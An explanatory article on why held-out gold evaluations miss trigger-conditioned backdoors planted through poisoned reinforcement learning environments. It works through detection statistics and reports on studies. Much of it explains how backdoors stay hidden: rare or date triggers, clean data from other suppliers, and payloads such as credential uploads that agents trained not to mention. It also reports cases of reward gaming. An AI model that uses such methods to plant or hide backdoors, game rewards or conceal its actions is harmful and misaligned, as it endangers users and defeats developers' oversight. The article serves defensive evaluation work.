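# Why held-out gold evaluations miss trigger-conditioned poisons from reinforcement learning environments

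## What are a gold evaluation and a trigger-conditioned poison?

Developers increasingly train language models in reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a software package containing a set of tasks, the tools for working on them, and a grader. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Many developers buy environments from outside firms, so outsiders influence what the model learns. A poison is training material that someone has altered so that the model learns something an attacker wants.

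The usual safeguard is a gold evaluation, in which the developer runs the trained model on trusted tasks kept out of training (the gold set) and compares its score with that of an earlier or clean model. This works well against poisons that make the model generally worse, but badly against a poison whose effect appears only under a rare condition, because the gold set may never contain that condition.

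### How a model learns in an environment

Bug fixing is the standard coding case. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe it roughly as follows. The environment contains a code repository, frozen at a point where some of its tests fail, along with an operating system and tools for editing and running code. The task prompt asks the model to fix the bug. The model reads files, changes them, runs commands and eventually stops. Then the verifier, the part of the environment that decides the reward, runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. Training on tasks whose answers a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. When a program can't check the answer, the verifier may be a second language model that grades against a rubric.

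A single score carries little information, since a pass on an easy task means less than a pass on a hard one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), therefore has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the group's average. If two of eight attempts at the bug pass, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts that average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, which gives each passing attempt +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the passing attempts more probable and the text of the failures less probable. A cap limits how far one update can move the model, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy.

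If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task, so labs want tasks of middling difficulty. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed asked for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

How the algorithm assigns credit matters more for poisoning. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same credit, so the calculation doesn't distinguish the edit that fixed the bug from a needless command in the same attempt. If the needless command turns up more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, training strengthens it too. A poisoned environment makes reward coincide with a behavior that the developer never asked for, and the update then strengthens that behavior.

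### Who builds environments

Barber and Denain, writing around the start of 2026, found four kinds of builder of reinforcement learning environments: specialized start-ups, older data firms such as Mercor and Surge, the labs' own teams, and software companies that make practice versions of their own products. Their interviewees mostly said a task cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

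The trade has kept growing since. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York start-up that builds imitations of office software for agents to practice in. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications and was already supplying the labs that build the most capable models. Mercor's network of more than five million outside experts writes the tasks and the verifiers, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the tasks run. One package can therefore contain the work of many people whom the lab never meets. New suppliers keep appearing. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million, some of it from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October Plato, a start-up that builds simulated jobs for agents, raised $16 million (Stanciuc,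 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

Suppliers may sell the same environment to several labs, so one bad environment could reach several companies' models. According to Barber and Denain, exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much, which gives buyers good reason to go without them.

The supplier need not be malicious. Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack in March 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the firm, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on Mercor's finances. An intruder in a supplier's systems, or one of its thousands of contractors, could alter a package that the supplier then sells in good faith.

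### Where a poison can enter

A poison can enter an environment through the task text. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted hidden behavior through the training prompts alone, without changing the verifier.

Attackers can also hide instructions in web pages or tool outputs, an attack studied in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025). A "teacher" agent reads and follows the instructions while recording demonstrations, and the developer then trains a second model on those bad examples. This is training by imitation and involves no reward. But Barber and Denain report that labs use reinforcement learning environments for imitation too, by collecting successful runs and training models to copy them.

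The verifier is the most direct route because it assigns the reward. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Rando and Tramèr corrupted the human feedback used to train a reward model, which is a learned grader. The language model trained against this grader produced harmful responses when a prompt contained the word "SUDO".

Finally, an attacker can tamper with the simulated world. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumed an attacker who could neither change the rewards nor see them. The malicious simulator altered only some of the agent's observations and the effects of some of its actions. This was enough to implant an action of the attacker's choosing in agents that played video games or controlled simulated robots, and the behavior carried over to a physical robot. None of these agents was a language model, so it is unclear how well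 this route would work on a coding agent. A careful buyer would probably begin by reading the verifier's code, but that is not enough, because a sound verifier rules out only one of these routes.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on environments from twelve suppliers and then uses it for a million tasks a day. Eleven suppliers' environments are sound, but the twelfth's contain a poison that teaches the agent a backdoor, which is a learned behavior that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. What the agent does when the trigger is present is called the payload.

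*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model answers Lima. In the poisoned version, a meaningless phrase in front of the question makes the model agree with the user instead. Without the phrase it behaves as before, so a tester searching by trial would have to guess the phrase.

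Triggers can look far more ordinary than that. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained agents that work at a computer's command line and compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's own request supplies. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker chose. The poison was in the web text used for the model's first training stage, not in an environment, but the same terms apply. A topic, a date, a list of available tools or a whole working context can also serve as a trigger.

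Three measures describe a backdoored model:

- The **clean score** is its performance on inputs that do not contain the trigger.
- The **attack success rate** is the share of triggered trials in which the payload occurs.
- The **false-trigger rate** is the share of trigger-free trials in which the payload occurs anyway.

The table gives invented counts for three versions of the company's coding agent. The gold set has 400 tasks, and an unpoisoned agent solves 60 percent of them.

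| Measure | Clean agent | Narrow backdoor | Leaky backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score: gold tasks solved | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 238 of 400 (59.5%) |
| Attack success rate: payloads on triggered tasks | 0 of 200 | 184 of 200 (92%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| False-trigger rate: payloads on trigger-free tasks | 0 of 5,000 | 0 of 5,000 | 60 of 5,000 (1.2%) |

A gold evaluation produces only the first row. Filling in the second row requires tasks that contain the trigger, and the third requires someone who can recognize the payload. People would probably notice the leaky backdoor in use, because at a million tasks a day, a 1.2 percent rate means about 12,000 payloads appear daily without the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would aim for the middle column.

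Real measurements follow a similar pattern. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes tests with 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 ordinary ones for each configuration. The attack success rate exceeded 94 percent in every configuration. One-word triggers also set off the attack on about 1 percent of ordinary queries, while longer triggers did so on at most 0.3 percent. Scores on a general conversation benchmark fell by less than 1 percent.

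These rates depend on how the experimenter counts successes. Hu and colleagues report a 92.7 percent success rate for their largest model with the file-path trigger, but they count a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produces the payload. That is sensible for an agent that will meet the trigger many times, but it can give a higher rate than counting a single attempt per prompt.

The false-trigger rate similarly depends on which trigger-free inputs are in the test. The same researchers saw no payloads on an ordinary set of command-line tasks, but a rate of up to 0.06 percent on prompts built like the triggered ones without the trigger. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024), the trigger consists of two halves spread over a conversation, so the trigger-free inputs of interest are those that contain only one half. For one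 of the two models tested, a single half set off the payload in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and the rate was close to zero when a search procedure had chosen the trigger.

### A classifier that passed its user's test

The idea that a backdoored model can pass a held-out test predates today's language models. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outside party to train an image classifier. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she accepts the network only if it reaches a target accuracy on a validation set that the trainer never sees.

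The first experiment used images of handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor. On triggered images, they gave the attacker's chosen label at least 99.91 percent of the time.

The second experiment used American road signs, with a small sticker as the trigger. A network without a backdoor classified 90.0 percent of clean signs correctly, and three backdoored networks classified between 87.1 and 90.2 percent correctly. With the sticker in place, the backdoored networks classified between 90.3 and 94.2 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

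Gu and colleagues concluded that validation testing alone could not detect the attack, because the validation set held only clean images. In the digit experiment, they had confirmed beforehand that the corner where they placed the trigger was dark in every unaltered image, so no validation set drawn from those images, however large, could have contained the trigger. Keeping the set secret did not help the user either, because the attack did not depend on knowing what was in it.

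Their attacker controlled all of training, and in that respect was stronger than a poisoned supplier. The supplier in the coding example controls one of twelve packages, and the company runs the training itself. But the acceptance test is the same in both cases.

### What "held out" guarantees

In the example, the company's engineers wrote the 400 gold tasks and checked the grading. None of the twelve suppliers took part. The company runs each new version of the agent on these tasks and compares the result with the previous version's.

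"Held out" means that the model did not train on these tasks, so it cannot have scored well by memorizing the answers. The gold evaluation also does not rely on the suppliers' verifiers, which may reward bad work. If training has made the agent worse at coding in general, the evaluation has a good chance of detecting the decline.

Held-out gold tasks need not resemble the inputs on which the poison acts. A held-out score estimates how the agent will do on new tasks of the same kind as the gold tasks, but an attacker can choose a trigger that rarely or never appears in such tasks. The company may learn nothing about the backdoor from a gold task, even one that is new to the model, difficult and correctly graded.

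If the trigger occurs in one of every 20,000 deployed tasks, an agent that handles a million tasks a day meets it 50 times. At the narrow backdoor's 92 percent success rate, the payload occurs in 46 of those tasks. If no gold task contains the trigger, the company measures its usual 60 percent solve rate and releases the agent. The company would not notice the problem from the daily solve rate in deployment either. Even if the agent failed all 50 triggered tasks, it would lose about 30 of its 600,000 daily solutions, and the rate would fall by 0.003 percentage points.

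## What damage does a gold evaluation catch?

A poison that makes the agent generally worse lowers its gold score by far more than 0.003 percentage points. If a supplier's faulty environments teach the coding agent to skip error messages, it will fail many ordinary tasks, including some of the 400 in the gold set. The company may miss a small drop, because even an unchanged agent scores a little differently each time.

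### How large a drop 400 tasks can show

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured that variation by running three models in twelve configurations, ten times per configuration, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning off random sampling did not help. On one task, two such runs matched for 93 tokens and then phrased a thought differently. They then searched different parts of the code, and one fixed the bug while the other broke the file.

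Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for telling a real change from noise. If an agent solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of $p$ = 60 percent on $n$ = 400 tasks, the standard error of one run is 2.45 points. The variances of two independent runs add, so the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, or 3.46 points. A difference is significant at the 5 percent level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 6.8 points here. An agent that used to solve 240 tasks would have to fall to 212 for the drop to be significant.

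A true drop of exactly 6.8 points would reach that threshold only about half the time, because random variation can raise or lower the measured score. An 80 percent chance of detection, the usual standard of statistical power, requires a true drop of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or 9.7 points.

The company can do better than this, because both versions of the agent attempt the same tasks. It can ignore the tasks on which they agree and count only those whose outcome changed. If a share $c$ of tasks changes outcome, and gains and losses roughly balance, the standard error of the difference is about

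$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}$$

If 10 percent of tasks change outcome, the standard error is 1.58 points. The threshold for significance falls to 3.1 points, and the drop needed for 80 percent power falls to 4.4 points. Of the 40 tasks that change, losing 27 and gaining 13 is a significant drop, but losing 26 and gaining 14 is not.

The 10 percent figure is slightly below what Bjarnason and colleagues' results imply. One agent they tested solved 63.5 percent of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, which implies that about 12 percent of tasks change outcome between two runs of the same agent. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance was usually close to $p(1-p)$, which corresponds to 24 percent of tasks changing at a 60 percent solve rate. Successive versions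 of one agent should be more alike than two arbitrary models, so their rate is probably closer to 12 percent than to 24 percent, but the company should measure it.

Repeated attempts help too. Miller's general formula for the smallest drop that a paired test detects with 80 percent power is

$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of attempts per task, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two versions' run-to-run variances on a fixed task, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks in the real change in solve probability. More attempts shrink only the run-to-run part. If the 10 percent of changed outcomes is all run-to-run noise, four attempts per task halve the smallest detectable drop, from 4.4 to 2.2 points. If half of the variance reflects real differences between the versions, four attempts reduce the detectable drop only to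 3.5 points, and no number of attempts can reduce it below 3.1.

| Comparison on 400 tasks at 60% | Significant at 5% | Detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent runs | 6.8 points | 9.7 points |
| Paired, 24% of tasks change | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Paired, 10% of tasks change | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Paired, 10% change, all of it run-to-run noise, four attempts each | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |

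Wang's data suggest that repeating an evaluation helps with the comparison a developer usually makes. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, real task-by-task differences contributed a standard error only about a sixth as large as the run-to-run standard error.

These figures hold only if the tasks are independent. If the company took ten bugs from each of 40 repositories, an agent that misunderstands one repository may fail all ten of its bugs. Miller found that on a popular reading test, accounting for such groups could make the standard error more than three times as large.

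More precision won't reveal the narrow backdoor, though, even if the company draws new gold tasks from its real traffic, where the trigger appears once in 20,000 tasks. The company would need about 870 million tasks to detect a 0.003-percentage-point drop with 80 percent power, still assuming that 10 percent of outcomes change.

### Reward gaming

Gold evaluations are well suited to catching reward gaming, in which a model learns to raise its training reward without doing what the developer wanted. Independent grading can reveal this when the training reward can't, because the reward rises whether or not the model is gaming it.

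In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate the true quality of every answer. A small model had to cite the features of a request that led an access-control program to allow or block it. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing nearly everything earned a high reward. Late in training, one answer cited eight features when only three mattered. After training, the flawed verifier's score was 0.940. On 96 held-out cases, the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667, whereas training with the exact verifier had raised it to 0.871.

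This was one narrow task, and the size of the damage varied. The flawed verifier did harm compared with the exact one in all ten replication runs, but the harm exceeded two standard errors in only seven. On real access-control policies, the gamed model still cited too many features, but a combined score for precision and completeness hid the problem.

The choice of baseline also matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes medical models trained with a weak or a strong verifier. The weak-verifier model's score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The strong-verifier model kept improving. A developer who compared only the first and last versions of the weak-verifier model would have seen an improvement and missed the decline.

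Some gaming also gets past trusted tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems with some tests visible and others hidden. On clearly specified problems, no solution that hard-coded the visible answers passed all the hidden tests. But in three cases an agent wrote a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem and still passed every test, because the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones.

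A gold set also needs a sound harness, the software that supplies the agent's prompt and tools. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests at the coding company Cursor in which 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro came from looking up the published fix. After Jain hid the repositories' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The tasks and their tests were the same in both runs, but the first score partly measured skill at finding answers.

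The grading itself may be poor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If the outcomes of 120 of the company's 400 gold tasks didn't depend on the quality of the agent's work, a 5-point drop on the other 280 would lower the overall score by only 3.5 points.

### Drift in general behavior

Training can also change how a model behaves outside the tasks it was trained on. A coding gold set won't show whether the agent has become more willing to help with fraud, but a developer can add held-out questions about such behavior and compare the answers in the same way.

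Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested how well this works by training two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. He first compared each model with itself to learn how much its answers varied when nothing had changed. The smallest shift he could reliably detect ranged from about 3 points on questions about self-interest to 23 points on a set of only 35 harmful requests. In an early trial covering seven kinds of behavior, the overall score did not move, although the models had clearly changed on some of them.

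The test settings mattered even more. One model that could reason in writing before answering was trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its answers about self-interest looked normal, so a developer that tested it only that way would have passed it. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than a version trained on sound advice.

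### The marks that crude backdoors leave

A backdoor can accidentally do broad damage, because training changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary inputs. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) looked for such side effects in roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The payloads included complying with harmful requests, writing in a harshly negative tone and disparaging a particular person. Each configuration also had a clean version, trained on the same data without the poison.

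Average accuracy on four public benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean versions' average. On the three that test science questions and common sense, most changes were near zero. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, changes ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points, according to a companion post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues. Backdoors that switched off refusals tended to lower the TruthfulQA score, while those that changed the model's tone tended to raise it. A developer would therefore miss many of these shifts by looking only for drops, and most of them by looking only at the four-benchmark average.

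The other mark was that many backdoored models became easier to jailbreak, so inputs other than the planted trigger could also get them to misbehave. One 8-billion-parameter model was trained to stop refusing when it saw the trigger. When given other strings, mostly random tokens, it complied with a median of 53 percent of harmful requests. Some models misbehaved even without added text. The strongest refusal backdoors in the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models had false-trigger rates of 23 and 45 percent. An ordinary safety test would flag such a model, even though no search method the researchers tried reliably found every trigger.

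A developer would find these signs harder to interpret than the researchers did. Hughes and colleagues compared each backdoored model with a clean counterpart, whereas the company in the example has only the agent's previous version. If the TruthfulQA score changes by 5 points after training on twelve suppliers' environments, legitimate training could be the cause.

The leaky coding agent described earlier is even harder to spot from its score. At a false-trigger rate of 1.2 percent, it would produce about five payloads in a run of 400 gold tasks. Even if every payload ruined the task, the agent would lose about three solved tasks, or 0.7 points. A paired test reliably detects a drop of 4.4 points, which would require the payload to spoil more than 7 percent of tasks.

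### Whether testers would notice a poisoned classifier

A constitutional classifier is a model that screens requests to an AI system and flags those that a written set of rules forbids. Before release, red-teamers actively look for jailbreaks that get past it. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) asked whether an insider could plant a backdoor in the classifier without weakening it so much that red-teamers would notice.

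Researchers trained classifiers to recognize biologically dangerous requests, using about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. At every size, 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the classifier pass nearly all harmful requests that contained the trigger. The poisoned classifiers also let through more of the harmful requests wrapped in prompt injections, text written to override a model's instructions. The damage was concentrated on these inputs because the trigger resembled a prompt injection. The classifiers showed no clear pattern of lost robustness on harmful requests without such wrapping.

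Even that damage often disappeared when the training data included correctly labeled prompt injections. A developer might well include such examples for good reasons and could then remove the warning sign without knowing there was a backdoor. Correctly labeled near-copies of the trigger had a similar effect, though neither kind of example worked every time, and with the near-copies it took 256 poisoned examples to plant the backdoor.

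The researchers repeated the experiment with Anthropic's internal training data, this time including near-copies of the trigger. With 128 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on all 100 test requests, and the classifier showed no large loss of robustness on either easy or hard jailbreaks. Bowers and colleagues concluded that developers would probably have deployed the classifier. However, the researchers ran only one trial at each poison level and used fixed sets of attacks. Human red-teamers adapt their attacks and might have found a weakness those sets missed.

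### Would a careful attacker leave the same marks?

Hughes and colleagues doubt that their backdoors resemble the most serious threats. They made them by supervised fine-tuning, a short round of training on example answers, and think a developer would be unlikely to release a model damaged in this way. An attacker who wants to reach users therefore has to avoid such damage. Reinforcement learning can repair some of the damage from supervised poisoning.

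Their own attempt at a stealthier attack only partly supports this. They penalized changes in the model's behavior on trigger-free inputs, which worked fairly well for backdoors that changed its tone. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter model, the average attack success rate for these backdoors was about 68 percent and the false-trigger rate about 3 percent. For refusal backdoors, the penalty cut the average attack success rate from 39 percent to about 9 percent. The method also ruined the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 25 percent on one common-sense benchmark while its clean counterpart scored about 78, a loss that any gold evaluation would catch.

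That failure matters for a poisoned supplier because the settings had worked on some smaller models, so a successful test on one model was a poor guide to the result on another. Bowers and colleagues' insider could add examples directly to the classifier's training set, whereas a poisoned supplier may never see the trained agent before its release. The supplier may therefore cause detectable damage by accident, which is a good reason to keep running gold evaluations. But the classifier experiments show that a backdoor can work on every triggered test request while ordinary robustness barely changes, so finding no damage is much weaker evidence than finding some.

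## Why can clean scores stay the same when a backdoor is learned?

A gold score is an average over tasks, so a trigger-conditioned payload can change it only through gold tasks that contain the trigger. If few do, the score hardly moves, however harmful the payload is. The agent tends to behave normally on the other tasks because they resemble the clean training tasks that rewarded normal behavior.

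### How far a backdoor can move the average

Suppose a share $p$ of the gold tasks contains the trigger. If the agent solves a share $s_0$ of the tasks without the trigger and a share $s_1$ of the tasks with it, its expected score is

$$S = (1-p)\,s_0 + p\,s_1$$

If the triggered tasks are otherwise no harder than the rest, an agent without the backdoor would score $s_0$. The backdoor therefore changes the score by $p(s_1 - s_0)$. Both solve rates lie between 0 and 1, so the change can't exceed $p$ in either direction.

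In the coding example, the trigger occurs in one in 20,000 deployed tasks. If the company draws its gold tasks from the same traffic, the backdoor can change the expected score by at most 0.005 percentage points. The standard error of one run on 400 tasks is 2.45 points, almost 500 times as large.

Even a much more common trigger can lower the average score too little to notice. After the poisoning, the small model in Khilar's example still answered about 88 percent of ordinary questions correctly, but it accepted the user's wrong suggestion on nearly all triggered ones. If ten of a test's 1,000 questions contained the trigger, the model would answer about 871 correctly instead of 880. That difference is smaller than the test's standard error of about ten questions.

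The table applies the formula to the coding agent, which normally solves 60 percent of tasks. It assumes that the payload always occurs when the trigger is present.

| Share of gold tasks with the trigger | Expected number among 400 | Drop if every triggered task fails | Drop if the agent solves them as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.003 points | 0 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.6 points | 0 |
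| 10% | 40 | 6 points | 0 |
| All | 400 | 60 points | 0 |

The paired test from the previous section reliably detects a drop of 4.4 points. A backdoor would cause a drop that large only if its trigger appeared in about 29 of the 400 tasks and the agent failed all of them.

The effect on the score is proportional to $p$, while the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of gold tasks, so detecting a trigger that is ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many tasks. If $p$ is zero, the expected score is $s_0$, and a larger gold set can't reveal the backdoor.

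A date trigger can make $p$ exactly zero in the gold set. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the date in their instructions reached 2026. A gold set with only earlier dates would have contained no triggered tasks, however large it was. Once 2026 arrived, every deployed task would have contained the trigger, so $p$ in the gold set can be a very poor guide to $p$ in use.

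A poison without a trigger can also barely change the average score. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, describes targeted attacks that change a classifier's answer to just one input, which hardly affects its accuracy.

All of this assumes that the poison does not change $s_0$. The broad damage described in the previous section is a change in $s_0$ and affects nearly every gold task, so a gold evaluation can catch it.

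### Two ways to miss a poison

The last column of the table is zero even when every gold task contains the trigger. A test can miss a poison because the trigger never occurs, or because nobody scores the property that changes when it does. More varied tasks may help when the trigger is missing, but the company will find an unscored payload only if it checks something new, such as the commands the agent runs besides the bug fix.

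Pallakonda and colleagues' agents could get past a test in both ways. The researchers started from models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and trained them on software tasks that an agent completes by issuing shell commands. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean counterpart on the same conversations without the poisoned half. They then gave the models 1,000 held-out requests twice, once with an earlier date and once with the trigger date.

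With the earlier date, the smaller poisoned model issued the command the user needed 88.0 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for its clean counterpart. The poisoned model attempted the upload in 0.3 percent of conversations with the earlier date and 99.6 percent of those with the trigger date.

In both models, 95 to 97 percent of the uploads came alongside the command the user needed. A grader that checked only for that command would have missed nearly all of them, even if every test conversation had contained the trigger. Reading the agents' replies would not have helped either, because no reply mentioned the upload under the standard test settings. Training caused this omission, since the original model mentioned the upload in more than 90 percent of its responses when Pallakonda and colleagues showed it the same command and its result.

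Public benchmarks were not much more useful. Across 18 of them, the larger poisoned models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model. The smaller poisoned models fell 5.9 to 6.6 points. A developer might well notice that loss, but fine-tuning can cause losses without any poison. On one tool-use benchmark, for instance, the larger poisoned models lost 6 to 8 points, and their clean counterpart lost about as much. On TruthfulQA, where many of Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models' scores had shifted, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart.

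### Why the behavior becomes conditional

Some of the reason lies in what training asks of the model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 harmful requests that the model should refuse and 400 triggered ones that it should answer. Training minimizes the sum of two errors:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(x, y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell(x \oplus t,\, y_t)$$

Here $x$ is a request, $t$ is the trigger, $x \oplus t$ is the request with the trigger inserted, $y$ is the refusal, and $y_t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The function $\ell$ measures how far the model is from producing the desired text.

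A model that uses the trigger to tell poisoned examples from clean ones can do well on both, while one that always refuses does badly on the poisoned examples and one that always complies does badly on the clean ones. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs*, directly linking the trigger to the attacker's answer is also the easiest solution, since the trigger almost never occurs in natural text.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of desired answers, but it creates similar pressures. In the coding example, eleven suppliers' verifiers reward fixing bugs. If the payload interferes with a fix, attempts that contain it score below their group's average, and GRPO makes the payload less likely on those tasks. The twelfth supplier's environments reward the payload when the trigger is present, so an agent that produces it only then earns the full reward in all twelve suppliers' environments.

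Training in the clean environments is unlikely to correct the triggered behavior directly. These environments never present the trigger, so once the agent has learned to distinguish triggered tasks from clean ones, it doesn't show the behavior there and the verifier can't penalize it. Clean training may still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because the agent uses the same weights for all its tasks.

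Pallakonda and colleagues measured how much the clean examples contribute by varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 training runs on the smaller model. They counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate reached 90 percent. In 36 runs with an installed backdoor, the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, and 31 of the resulting models produced the payload on at most 2 percent of trigger-free prompts. In the 27 runs where the poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 models stayed at or below 2 percent.

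Clean data therefore made the backdoor harder to discover by accident. In the coding example, the poisoned supplier wouldn't have to provide clean data, because the other eleven suppliers do.

### Clean data can strengthen the backdoor

Clean examples can help create a backdoor, as well as confine its payload to the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that did almost nothing on their own but produced a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

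Clarke and colleagues' first experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. The model Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

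Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4 percent of answers.

The effect also occurred without subliminal learning:

- **Bird names.** The poisoned examples were 600 requests from Michael, answered with bird names that had been in use in the nineteenth century and have since disappeared. Alone, they made Qwen3-8B write like someone from that century in 8.1 percent of its answers to Michael. With 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9 percent. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers found it lenient.
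- **Handwritten digits.** A small image classifier trained on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. It learned to call these digits 7 when they had the patch, with or without clean data. But the patch worked on only 9.8 percent of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, it worked on 60.5 percent.

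The experiment most relevant to reinforcement learning environments used examples of reward gaming on small tasks. Each example included an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks the model only to pass the grading script. Developers use such prompts hoping that the model will connect the bad behavior with the instruction and avoid that behavior when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

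Clarke and colleagues then asked the trained models open-ended questions unrelated to grading, and a language model judged whether the answers were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile to people's interests. When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7 percent of answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, not far above the untrained model's 4.3 percent. When only 20 percent were poisoned, the rate was 15.7 percent under the inoculation prompt and 4.5 percent under the ordinary prompt, the latter about the same as for the untrained model.

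The training set stayed the same size, so the clean examples replaced poisoned ones. About 194 poisoned examples had a larger effect in a mixture than 970 had alone. The researchers reported each run's highest rate during training, so the final model might have scored lower. A prompt that merely resembled the inoculation prompt also raised the rate, from the untrained model's 5.0 percent to 9.5 percent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likens this kind of behavior to a backdoor that a model learns by accident.

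To explain the effect, Clarke and colleagues use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears together with the task, such as writing a list of numbers, so the model could attribute the trait to either. Let $u$ be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task, and $v$ the part it attributes to the trigger. Their result follows from minimizing

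$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are $n_p$ and $n_c$, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second grows with the number of clean examples, because they show the task without the trait, so attributing the trait to the task increases the error on them. The constants $a$ and $c$ come from the penalty. The researchers assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task takes up far more of the prompt than a name and needs only a small coefficient.

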